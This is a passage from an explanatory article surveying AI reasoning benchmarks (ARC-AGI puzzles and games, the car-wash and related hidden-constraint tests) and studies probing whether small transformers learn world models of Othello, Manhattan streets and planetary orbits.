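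Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle the first grid contains green outlines, some closed and some with gaps, and the second is the same except that the space inside every closed outline is yellow. People need about 30 seconds for a puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's account of the series. The only knowledge they need is basic ideas about objects and shapes.

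The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the secret puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written steps. The best contest score in 2024 was 55.5%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles. The breakthrough that year was test-time training, in which a network briefly trains further on the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 then made progress on the puzzles too, and frontier models have since come close to full marks. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models that answer without writing out their working still did poorly in March 2026.

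ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same grids but combines several rules in a puzzle. For example, a key at the edge may pair each colour with a number of holes, and the solver has to recolour every shape according to how many holes it has. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people, who took about five minutes per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* describes how the best systems of 2025 proposed a solution, checked it and tried again. This method suits the puzzles because a rule that does not reproduce the given examples must be wrong.

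The winning score in the 2025 contest was 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the next contest with 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. Her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, gives the same figures and adds that her system ran without internet access.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, was the benchmark's first major change of format since 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation wanted to test exploration, planning and memory, which a puzzle does not require when all its information is on the page. The new tests are small games on a 64-by-64 grid, with no explanation of the rules or the aim. A player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can also click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts.

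The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. One of them, tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player sees only coloured cells and has to find out by experimenting what the keys do, how the guards and patrols behave, and what completes a level. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people completed each game, not that a typical person would complete them all.

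The score depends on the number of actions as well as on success. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system uses *a*, the system receives

(*h*/*a*)²

for that level, with a cap slightly above the human standard. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who completed the level, so people who gave up do not affect it. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline receives 25%, and one that needs ten times as many receives 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count as zero.

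This scoring makes low results look worse than a simple count of completed levels would. In a game of five levels, the first carries one fifteenth of the weight. A system that completed only the first level of every such game, using 3.7 times as many actions as the baseline, would score 0.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any frontier model at the release, also 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok-4.20 0.1%.

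Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. The set-ups differ in their harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own tools for managing long conversations, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the earlier conversation when it grows too long.

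Scores have risen further since September. The December figures in this table come from Faisal, who writes for a small technology site. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3 | 100 |
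| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2 | – |

Comparisons between models make sense only within a column. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times as high.

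### One model with two scores

Astra has the same parameters in both harnesses, so the 37-point difference between its best scores in each depends on what it retains from one move to the next. The amount of reasoning before each move affects its score much more in the standard harness than in the provider adapter. In the standard harness, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. In the provider adapter, it scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none" and at most 99.9% with more.

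OpenAI had found the same thing with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. In one game, no frontier model had got past the first level in the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol completed all six levels once the harness retained its reasoning and condensed the conversation. The most likely explanation is that the models often worked out a game's rules and then lost part of what they had learned, which could lead them to repeat plans that had already failed.

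Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that Astra's top score relied on proprietary software that rival developers cannot use. But Gemini 4 Argon gained even more from an adapter than Astra did, so the effect is not limited to OpenAI's software. The people who tested the games could also remember their earlier thoughts without writing them down, so in this respect the adapter is closer to the human test. ARC Prize says that a future AGI should succeed in the standard harness too. Deciding what to write down is a useful skill, and the standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions.

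Other harnesses supply more than memory. Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on public games the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that strategies people devise for known games do not carry over to unseen ones. This criticism applies much less to the provider adapter, which is a general tool for long conversations.

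### Better generalisation or wider training

Fast gains on these tests may mean that models have become better at handling cases unlike their training data, or that the training data now covers the kind of case in the test. Keeping the questions secret keeps those exact questions out of the training data, but not similar ones. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles like the public ones, then train on the working from solutions that pass an automatic check. After millions of rounds, a secret puzzle may be new in its details but close to puzzles in the training data.

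The foundation believes that this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Part of its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the grids as numbers, and the foundation's prompt did not include the test's name or the colour each number stands for. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as the ARC puzzles do. Its training data must have included ARC material, though this does not show how much of its score depended on that material.

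Specialised systems are another reason not to infer general ability from an ARC-AGI-2 score. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. The winning score on the secret puzzles a year earlier was lower, and came from a model about fifty times larger. A network as small as the one Faisal mentions can hardly have a broad understanding of the world.

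The case for better generalisation is stronger on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation published only 25 games, made them easier than the 110 secret ones, and gave the secret games mostly different mechanics. It also used random play to check that levels after the first were practically impossible to complete by luck. Astra, run at maximum effort in the provider adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average, which a system trying moves blindly could not do.

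Astra's notes also fit this reading. The model devised a compact notation during play and used it to record where objects were, how they interacted and which actions should follow. In a separate trial where it could run code, Astra wrote a program for the maze game that compared its predictions with what then happened in the game. This is close to a world model, at least for one small game at a time.

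Developers could still have trained their models on similar games. They had known the format since a preview in July 2025 and could have generated thousands of games of their own. The foundation tries to discount systems prepared specially for the test, but it cannot inspect a company's training data. Such practice might teach a model to explore any small game on a grid, which is a real skill but much narrower than coping with unfamiliar situations in general. ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which situations outside them often lack.

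First scores on a new kind of test are better evidence than later ones, because developers have had no chance to prepare. The models that scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 belonged to a generation that had already made great progress on the grid puzzles. Much of that progress, then, had not carried over to games. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and it will require models to come up with new ideas, not just apply known ones. If Astra and its rivals have learned to deal with novelty in general, their first scores on it should be well above 1%.

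## Everyday questions with an unstated condition

The ARC games are new to every player, but a model can also fail on questions about familiar things. The right answer to such a question often depends on an unstated condition, and a tempting wrong answer would be right if that condition did not exist. To answer correctly, a model has to identify the one fact that matters among everything the question leaves unsaid, which is a version of the frame problem.

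### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) proposed an early test of this kind in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. It uses pairs of sentences and asks what a pronoun refers to in each. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader has to know that an object fits inside a container only if it is smaller than the container. The researchers therefore expected that a program would need common sense to answer many such pairs.

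Programs did badly for some years, and the best entry in a 2016 contest answered 58% of its questions correctly. In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, Trinh and Le (2018) replaced the pronoun with each candidate and chose the sentence to which a language model assigned a higher probability, comparing, for example, "because the trophy is too big" with "because the suitcase is too big". This method got about 64% right. In *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues trained a language model on tens of thousands of similar sentences, and it answered 90% of the original questions correctly.

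This success did not settle whether the models had common sense. Some of the sentences can be solved by word association. In "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", a program can work out what "it" refers to just from the link between "racecar" and "fast". In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave credit only when a model got both sentences in a pair right. Under that rule, popular language models that had not trained on such sentences did no better than chance. Much of the progress therefore came from training on the format. Test contamination may also have contributed, since the original sentences had been on the web for years.

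### Walk or drive?

The car-wash question spread from a post on Mastodon in February 2026. The right answer is to drive, even if the car wash is only 50 metres away, because the car has to be there.

Opper, which sells access to many models through one interface, put the question to 53 of them. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that 11 chose "drive" on a single run. The company then asked each model ten more times, and only five chose "drive" every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 chose it seven times, and 33 models, including the newer GPT-5.2, never did.

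Ten runs are too few to show that a model reliably succeeds or fails. A model that chooses "drive" 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of doing so ten times in a row, and one that chooses it 26% of the time has the same chance of never choosing it in ten runs. A model can also choose correctly for a bad reason. On the first run, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later runs, it made the same argument but concluded "walk" every time.

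Opper also had a partner company put the question to 10,000 people with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich compares this with GPT-5's seven out of ten, but the first figure is the share of people who answered correctly, while the second is how often a single model did. Opper has a commercial interest in the result, because Wunderlich recommends supplying models with more context, which the company's products do. However, Opper published the data from every run.

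A single question cannot show how general the failure is. For *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) wrote 100 questions in 20 categories and tested eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic on them. In one, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the owner asks whether to walk or sail there. In another, the internet connection is down, and the question is whether to search online for help or call the provider. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3% right, and GPT-4o got 39.7%. The eight models averaged 40% on the five questions in the boat question's category.

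Extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's score on those five questions by 13.3 points and lowered Claude's by 6.7. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the totals imply three. Each model therefore gave 15 answers in the category, and a change of 6.7 points is one answer. BrainBench also has no human baseline.

Questions about vehicles are not especially hard for models. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes 500 everyday questions with constraints, 211 of which were missed by at least one tested model. The share missed by at least one model was 24% for questions about positioning, handing over or loading a vehicle, compared with 59% for questions about functional or diagnostic tests.

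### How distance competes with the purpose of the trip

The Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) has a wider range of questions. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, build on this benchmark, which they had created with colleagues. It combines four kinds of tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with five kinds of hidden constraint:

- an object has to be at the destination, as at the car wash
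- the chosen means cannot do the job, as when one person would have to carry a 500-pound safe upstairs
- a precondition fails, as when someone plans to drive on a flat tyre
- the place does not offer the service, as when a petrol station does not repair tyres
- a step or a time window is missing, as when the shop is closed

The HOB team first examined how the constraint enters the decision. They used seven models whose parameters are public, and measured how probable each model found "walk" and "drive" as its final answer, without letting it write anything first. The decision score is

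*s* = log P(walk) − log P(drive),

which is positive when the model favours walking and negative when it favours driving. The team varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for a trip to the car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop. Distance is a good reason to walk or drive to a coffee shop. For the car wash it should make no difference, so the score of a model that applied the constraint would stay below zero at every distance.

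Six of the seven models behaved differently. Qwen3-32B, from Alibaba, is typical. At 10 metres its score for the coffee shop was 8.4, meaning it gave "walk" about 4,400 times the probability of "drive". For the car wash the score was 4.9, or about 130 times the probability. The purpose of the trip changed the odds a great deal but didn't change the choice. Both scores fell as the distance grew. Among the distances tested, "drive" first became the more probable answer at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash, while "walk" was still more probable for a car wash one kilometre away.

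The constraint therefore shifts the whole curve towards driving, much as a somewhat longer distance would, but does not control it. The curves for the two trips correlated at between 0.80 and 0.97 across the seven models, but that alone means little because any two curves that fall with distance will correlate. Six models first favoured driving to the car wash at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, which is more informative.

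The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving even at 10 metres, yet it chose "drive" in only one of Opper's ten runs. The two tests differed in wording and format, so these probabilities may not reliably predict what a model will write. Models also do not always follow the tempting cue. When asked how to get a heavy purchase home, four of six models chose the feasible option at every distance.

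The first version of the study, from March 2026, emphasised a related measurement. It reported that hiding the distance in the question changed the score up to 38 times as much as hiding the goal. The revised version treats this result only as a rough ranking, because the ratio depends heavily on what replaces the hidden phrase.

### Scoring questions in pairs

A model that always recommends the more cautious action, such as driving or hiring movers, correctly answers every question with a hidden constraint, even if it never considers the constraint. To detect this, a test needs a second version of each question without the constraint.

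HOB had such versions from the start, and Li and colleagues note that 12 of 14 models did worse on them than on the originals, by up to 39 points. However, the rewriting changed too many other details. In one pair, the person who wanted a clean car became someone picking up a gift card from the car-wash counter. The two versions also differed in length by about ten words on average, so a change in a model's answer could have had several causes.

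For the revised version, the team built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of questions in which one small edit removes the constraint but leaves the goal and the two options unchanged. For example, one question might be how to get to the car wash when the car is parked at home, and the other how to get there when the car is already at the car wash. The two versions differ in length by at most two words. In July 2026, the team asked each of ten models every question seven times.

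They scored the answers by selectivity:

*S* = P(cautious action when the constraint holds) − P(cautious action when it is removed)

A model that is always cautious has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0, as does one that tosses a coin, while a model that is cautious exactly when it should be has a selectivity of 1. GPT-5.4 chose the cautious action with probability 0.92 when the constraint held and 0.31 when it was removed, so its selectivity was 0.61. Claude Opus 4.6 had probabilities of 1.00 and 0.18, so its selectivity was 0.82.

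The last two columns of the table count the pairs in which a model's usual answer was the same for both versions, so it was wrong on one of them.

| | Cautious, constraint holds | Cautious, constraint removed | Selectivity | Cautious both times | Convenient both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 12 | 0 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | – | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 13 | 3 |
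| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 19 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 19 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 23 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 26 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 19 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 29 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 39 | 19 |

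Paired scoring changes the order of the models. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes when the constraint held, but it ranks fourth by selectivity because it often applied constraints that were absent. All ten models made this error in more pairs than they made the opposite error, missing a constraint that held. The car-wash question alone can't reveal the more common error because it tests only for missed constraints.

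Models missed constraints mainly when an object had to be at the destination. In the 16 pairs of that kind, they chose the cautious action 73% of the time when it was needed, compared with 92% when the means could not do the job and over 99% for the other three kinds. On the items that required an object at the destination, Llama 4 Scout scored 28% and GPT-5.4 scored 47%, although GPT-5.4 scored 100% on every other kind. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of these items right, so the weakness is not inevitable with current training methods.

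The kinds of constraint may differ in how much the question's wording reveals them. A question about a flat tyre or a 500-pound safe mentions the obstacle, so the model only has to recognise that it matters. "I want to wash my car" mentions no obstacle, so the model has to work out where the car will be after the owner walks away. This difference would explain the pattern, though HOB did not test it directly.

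### Prompts that seem to help

Some instructions greatly improve answers to the original car-wash question. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 20 trials per condition. The model scored 0% when given only the question, and 85% when also told to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before concluding. Giving it facts about the user instead, including where the car was parked, raised the score only to 30%.

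The gain from such an instruction can shrink or disappear when the instruction is part of a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up study, tested the same instruction on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model scored 100% with the instruction alone, but 0% and 30% when the instruction was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind that companies use in their products. With the prompt that scored 30%, seven of the 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those seven recommended driving. Four other answers recommended driving without mentioning that the car had to be there.

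Neither study included a version of the question in which walking was the right answer, so the instruction might only have made the model more likely to say "drive". The HOB team tested this possibility on CORE-100. They put an instruction before each question, such as to list the conditions the goal requires or to break the goal into steps. The first version of their study had reported that this type of prompt raised HOB scores by six to nine points.

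Most of the benefit disappeared under paired scoring. Across 12 planned comparisons, covering three instructions and four models, only one improvement remained significant after correction for the number of tests, a 0.04 increase in DeepSeek R1's selectivity. When GPT-5.4 listed the conditions first, it hardly improved on questions with a constraint and became about five points more cautious on those without. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent resource in the question was missing, made DeepSeek R1 more cautious by 31 points on questions where caution was wrong.

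When Llama 4 Scout listed the conditions first, its overall score on HOB rose by 6.6 points, but its score on questions with a hidden constraint fell by 9.9, a loss that the overall score alone could hide. These results do not show that prompting can never work, because the tests used only one wording of each instruction, and Claude Opus 4.6 had no room to improve on questions where the constraint held.

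Li and colleagues report far more damage from similar instructions. In their tests, the gap between accuracy with the constraint and accuracy without it widened by 44 to 47 points on average. Grading could explain some of the difference between the two studies. The CORE-100 team used a simple program to read the chosen option, then checked the program against a language model judge. When the judge's instructions described the constraint, it agreed with the program on only 25 of 120 answers to questions without the constraint. With neutral instructions, it agreed on all 120. A judge told that the car has to be moved will mark "walk" as wrong even when the car is already there. It is not known whether this happened in Li and colleagues' study, but CORE-100's scores avoid this error because they do not depend on a judge.

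### Objections to the tests

One objection is that the wording misleads. People rarely ask questions with obvious answers, so someone who asks whether to walk to the car wash may seem to have a reason not to bring the car. CORE-100 addresses much of this objection by having five people rate each version of each question. The team kept a pair only if at least four of the five preferred the same action, with the preference reversed in the other version. They excluded 24 of 141 candidate pairs, some because the constraint itself was debatable, such as whether household bleach is safe to use in a pool. An unusual question might still confuse a model more than a person, and the raters found the versions without the constraint somewhat less natural.

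People also make this mistake, as 28.5% of Opper's respondents did. The CORE-100 raters did much better, choosing the cautious action 96.5% of the time when the constraint held. They were trained annotators working through a set of questions, while Opper's respondents saw one question and two buttons. People who answer without thinking are therefore a poor standard for human ability, but may be a fair one for how people use common sense when they are not paying attention.

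The human score on CORE-100 is also too high, because it comes from the same ratings used to select the questions, and that selection removed any pair the raters disagreed on. The raters also saw revised versions of 40 scenarios that they had rated before. The HOB team acknowledges this and notes that a fair comparison would need new raters. Against new raters, DeepSeek V4 Pro's slight lead might be larger and the other models' deficits smaller. Comparisons between models do not depend on the human score.

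A forced choice between two options also prevents models from asking where the car is, which would be a sensible response. But the original HOB allowed free answers, and the 14 models tested still chose correctly only 61.5% of the time when an object had to be present. Free answers are harder to grade. In a check of 300 responses, people agreed with HOB's automatic judge about 90% of the time. The first version of the study had reported almost perfect agreement.

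### Recognising a constraint without acting on it

The newest models in these tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, are both from April 2026, and neither had solved the problem. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 tasks that are impossible for an everyday reason but include numbers that can prompt a model to calculate. The types of task include carrying water with a slotted spoon and lighting a lighter 50 metres under water. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the obstacle and refused to go ahead on 54.8% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 on 45.5%. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored 44.5% and 41.2%.

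These scores do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept only tasks that a strong reasoning model had already failed. They also found that scores rose when the prompt included a short instruction to check feasibility first. But every task in the set is impossible, so an instruction that made a model refuse everything would also raise the scores.

The models' answers are better evidence of what they knew. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, noticed the problem and refused on 27% of the tasks, but on 44% it noticed the problem and went along with the request anyway. Wu and colleagues took cases of this kind from four models and asked about the underlying fact alone, without the plan or the numbers. The models answered correctly in over 90% of these cases, so they knew the fact but had not based their original answer on it.

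Li and colleagues looked for the same gap inside two smaller models. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to tell whether a question contained the constraint. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. This shows the information is present, though the classifier may have relied partly on differences in wording between the versions.

They then recorded each model's internal activity when the question stated the constraint outright, and copied part of that activity into the same model as it processed the ordinary question. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 600, and the copying had much less effect when the constraint was absent. In GPT-OSS-20B, it did almost nothing, even though the classifier could detect the constraint there too.

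## Models trained on worlds whose rules are known

A classifier can find a hidden constraint in the internal activity of Qwen3-14B, but the classifier may be responding to the wording of the questions. Such doubts are hard to settle with a large language model, because nobody has a record of the state of the world behind each sentence it trained on. Researchers therefore also train small models on board games, street maps and simulated physics. They know the rules of these worlds, so a program can compute the exact state at every step, while the model receives only a sequence of moves or positions. Researchers can check whether the model represents the state, and whether it uses that representation.

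### Reading a board from a network's activations

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on games written as lists of squares, only to predict a legal next move. They gave it no description of the board, of which squares were neighbours or of how discs change colour.

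After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To test whether it had memorised the games, researchers trained another copy without any game that opened on square C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate on ordinary test games rose only to 0.02%.

The team then tested whether the network represented the board internally. As a network processes an input, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called activations. The team trained probes, which are separate and much smaller networks, to predict from the activations alone whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares. On an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, the same kind of probe was wrong on at least 25%, so most of the information came from what the model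 had learned rather than from the probe.

Simpler probes, which only add up the activations with fixed weights, were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that these probes work if the discs are labelled as the current player's and the opponent's, with the labels swapping every turn, instead of as black and white.

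A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test for use, Li and colleagues edited the activations. Suppose a square holds a white disc and the altered board B′ has a black one there. The team shifted the activations *x* in the direction that makes the probe report B′:

*x*′ = *x* − α ∂ℓ(*p*(*x*), B′)/∂*x*

Here *p*(*x*) is the probe's output, the loss ℓ measures how far that output is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. The calculation resembles ordinary training, except that it changes the activations instead of the parameters. The team repeated the edit in every later layer, because those layers could otherwise restore the old board from the earlier moves. The team then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on B′.

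Over 1,000 positions, the edited network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards cannot have appeared in Othello-GPT's training data, so it must compute legal moves from its representation of the board.

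The result holds across several network designs. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven types of language model, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

### A taxi model with an impossible map

Predicting legal moves is a weak test of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game like Connect Four on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Any column with room is a legal move, so a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, is right in more than 99% of positions.

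They applied a stricter test to three models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. The true world is a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments. Each training example gives a start, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N" or "SW". One model was trained on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths to imitate varying traffic, and the third on random walks through the streets. All three were transformers, the type of network behind most current language models.

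On new pairs of start and destination, 96% to 99% of the generated routes were valid, and 97% of the shortest-route model's routes were the shortest possible. Nearly every predicted turn was legal. A probe correctly identified the taxi's current intersection in more than 90% of cases.

The team then added two measures, compression and distinction, each scored from 0 to 1. Compression tests whether a model treats two routes to the same intersection as equivalent. If both rides also have the same destination, any continuation that is possible after one must be possible after the other. Distinction tests whether the model recognises continuations that are possible from one place but not from another.

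They also forced the taxi off its route by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The last four columns show the percentage of routes that were valid at different probabilities of a forced turn at each step.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | No detours | 1% | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
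| Shortest, varied street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

The models trained on sensible routes failed as soon as they had to leave them. The model trained on random walks recovered from most detours. When the team forced it to take its lowest-ranked legal turn 75% of the time, it still produced a valid route in 51% of cases.

To show what the random-walk model had learned, Vafa and colleagues drew a map from 6,400 of its routes. Their program added a false street only when no real one fit the route. The map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers that do not exist. The team then inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so random errors could not explain the first map's flaws. The team concluded that the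 model's internal map was incoherent.

### An accurate map inside the same model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk model and reached a different conclusion. They could identify the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. A probe given the activations and a turn could also identify the next intersection for 89% of legal turns at intersections outside the probe's training data. The model therefore represented both the intersections and the streets between them.

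They tested whether the model used its representation of the taxi's position by "teleporting" the taxi. With the taxi one turn from its destination, they edited the model's activations to represent the taxi at another intersection, from which a different turn led to the same destination. In 200 such cases, the model chose the correct turn for the edited position 93% of the time. It chose that turn 8% of the time when the edit used random intersections, and never without the edit.

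The model also had what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a representation of the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

A model with an accurate map can still route a taxi down streets that don't exist because its representations of intersections overlap. The model has to fit thousands of intersections into 1,600 activations per layer. Usually the signal for the current intersection is strong enough for the overlap not to matter. When the signal weakens, the representation of another intersection can become more active, and the model may output a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is.

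The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides like those in training fit this description, compared with 5.4% in the rides used to draw the map. Forced detours produce many more such positions because the least likely turn nearly always leads away from the destination. Most of the errors in the strange map therefore came from situations that were rare in training.

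The compression test has a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection. The model located the taxi correctly after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The model's errors came later, during the long continuations that the test depends on.

As a final check, the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Weak position signals therefore explain a good part of the failures, but the taxi still failed on more than a quarter of the detours.

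This counts against the original conclusion only for the random-walk model. The conclusion fits the model trained on shortest routes much better. In that model, the researchers could identify only 12.7% of intersections with 90% accuracy, and the model completed none of the detours. Its training data rarely included a taxi going the wrong way, so training did little to teach it what lies there.

Training data had the same effect in Othello. Vafa and colleagues found that the copy of Othello-GPT trained on random games kept making nearly perfect moves after forced detours, while the copy trained on championship games failed at once. Championship games show better play but cover much less of what can happen on the board. The championship set was also far smaller, so the players' strategy may not be the only cause.

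### Accurate orbits and a false law of gravity

The taxi and Othello experiments test a model mainly on the task it was trained for. A world model should also help with other questions about the same world. Johannes Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses was enough to predict their positions, but Isaac Newton's laws also explained the ellipses and applied to other problems. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits makes the same advance.

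Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were very accurate. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

The team then fine-tuned the model, meaning that they trained it a little further on a new task. It now had to give the force between a planet and its sun. Under Newton's law,

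*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *G* is a constant, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The model received the true force at 1% of the positions in our own solar system and had to supply the rest. Its answers were poor in both size and direction.

In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, the team used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind the model's answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). The search found Newton's law every time from the answers of a simple method that received the true masses and distances, so it could have found the law if the model had followed it.

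One possible objection to this test is that a list of positions can't fully determine the force, because a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit when the sun is far heavier. The team reduced this problem by supplying two true forces for each test system, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does depend on both masses. That model did no better, so the missing information about mass can't fully explain the poor results.

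### Respecting and distinguishing state

The inductive bias probe, from the same study as the force experiment, tests the model on many new tasks instead of one. It repeatedly fine-tunes the model on small sets of made-up data and measures how the model extends each set to new cases, whereas an ordinary probe reads the model's activations. If the model has learned the postulated world model, its answers should depend on the state and not on how the state came about.

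The simplest example is a walker on a line of numbered positions. The walker starts at position 1, and each letter in a sequence moves it one place left (L) or right (R). Sequences A ("R") and B ("RLR") both end at position 2, while sequence C ("RR") ends at position 3. In each run, the researcher gives every position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on some labelled sequences. The copy must then label other sequences, in this case A, B and C.

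This table shows how three invented models might answer, in the order A, B, C.

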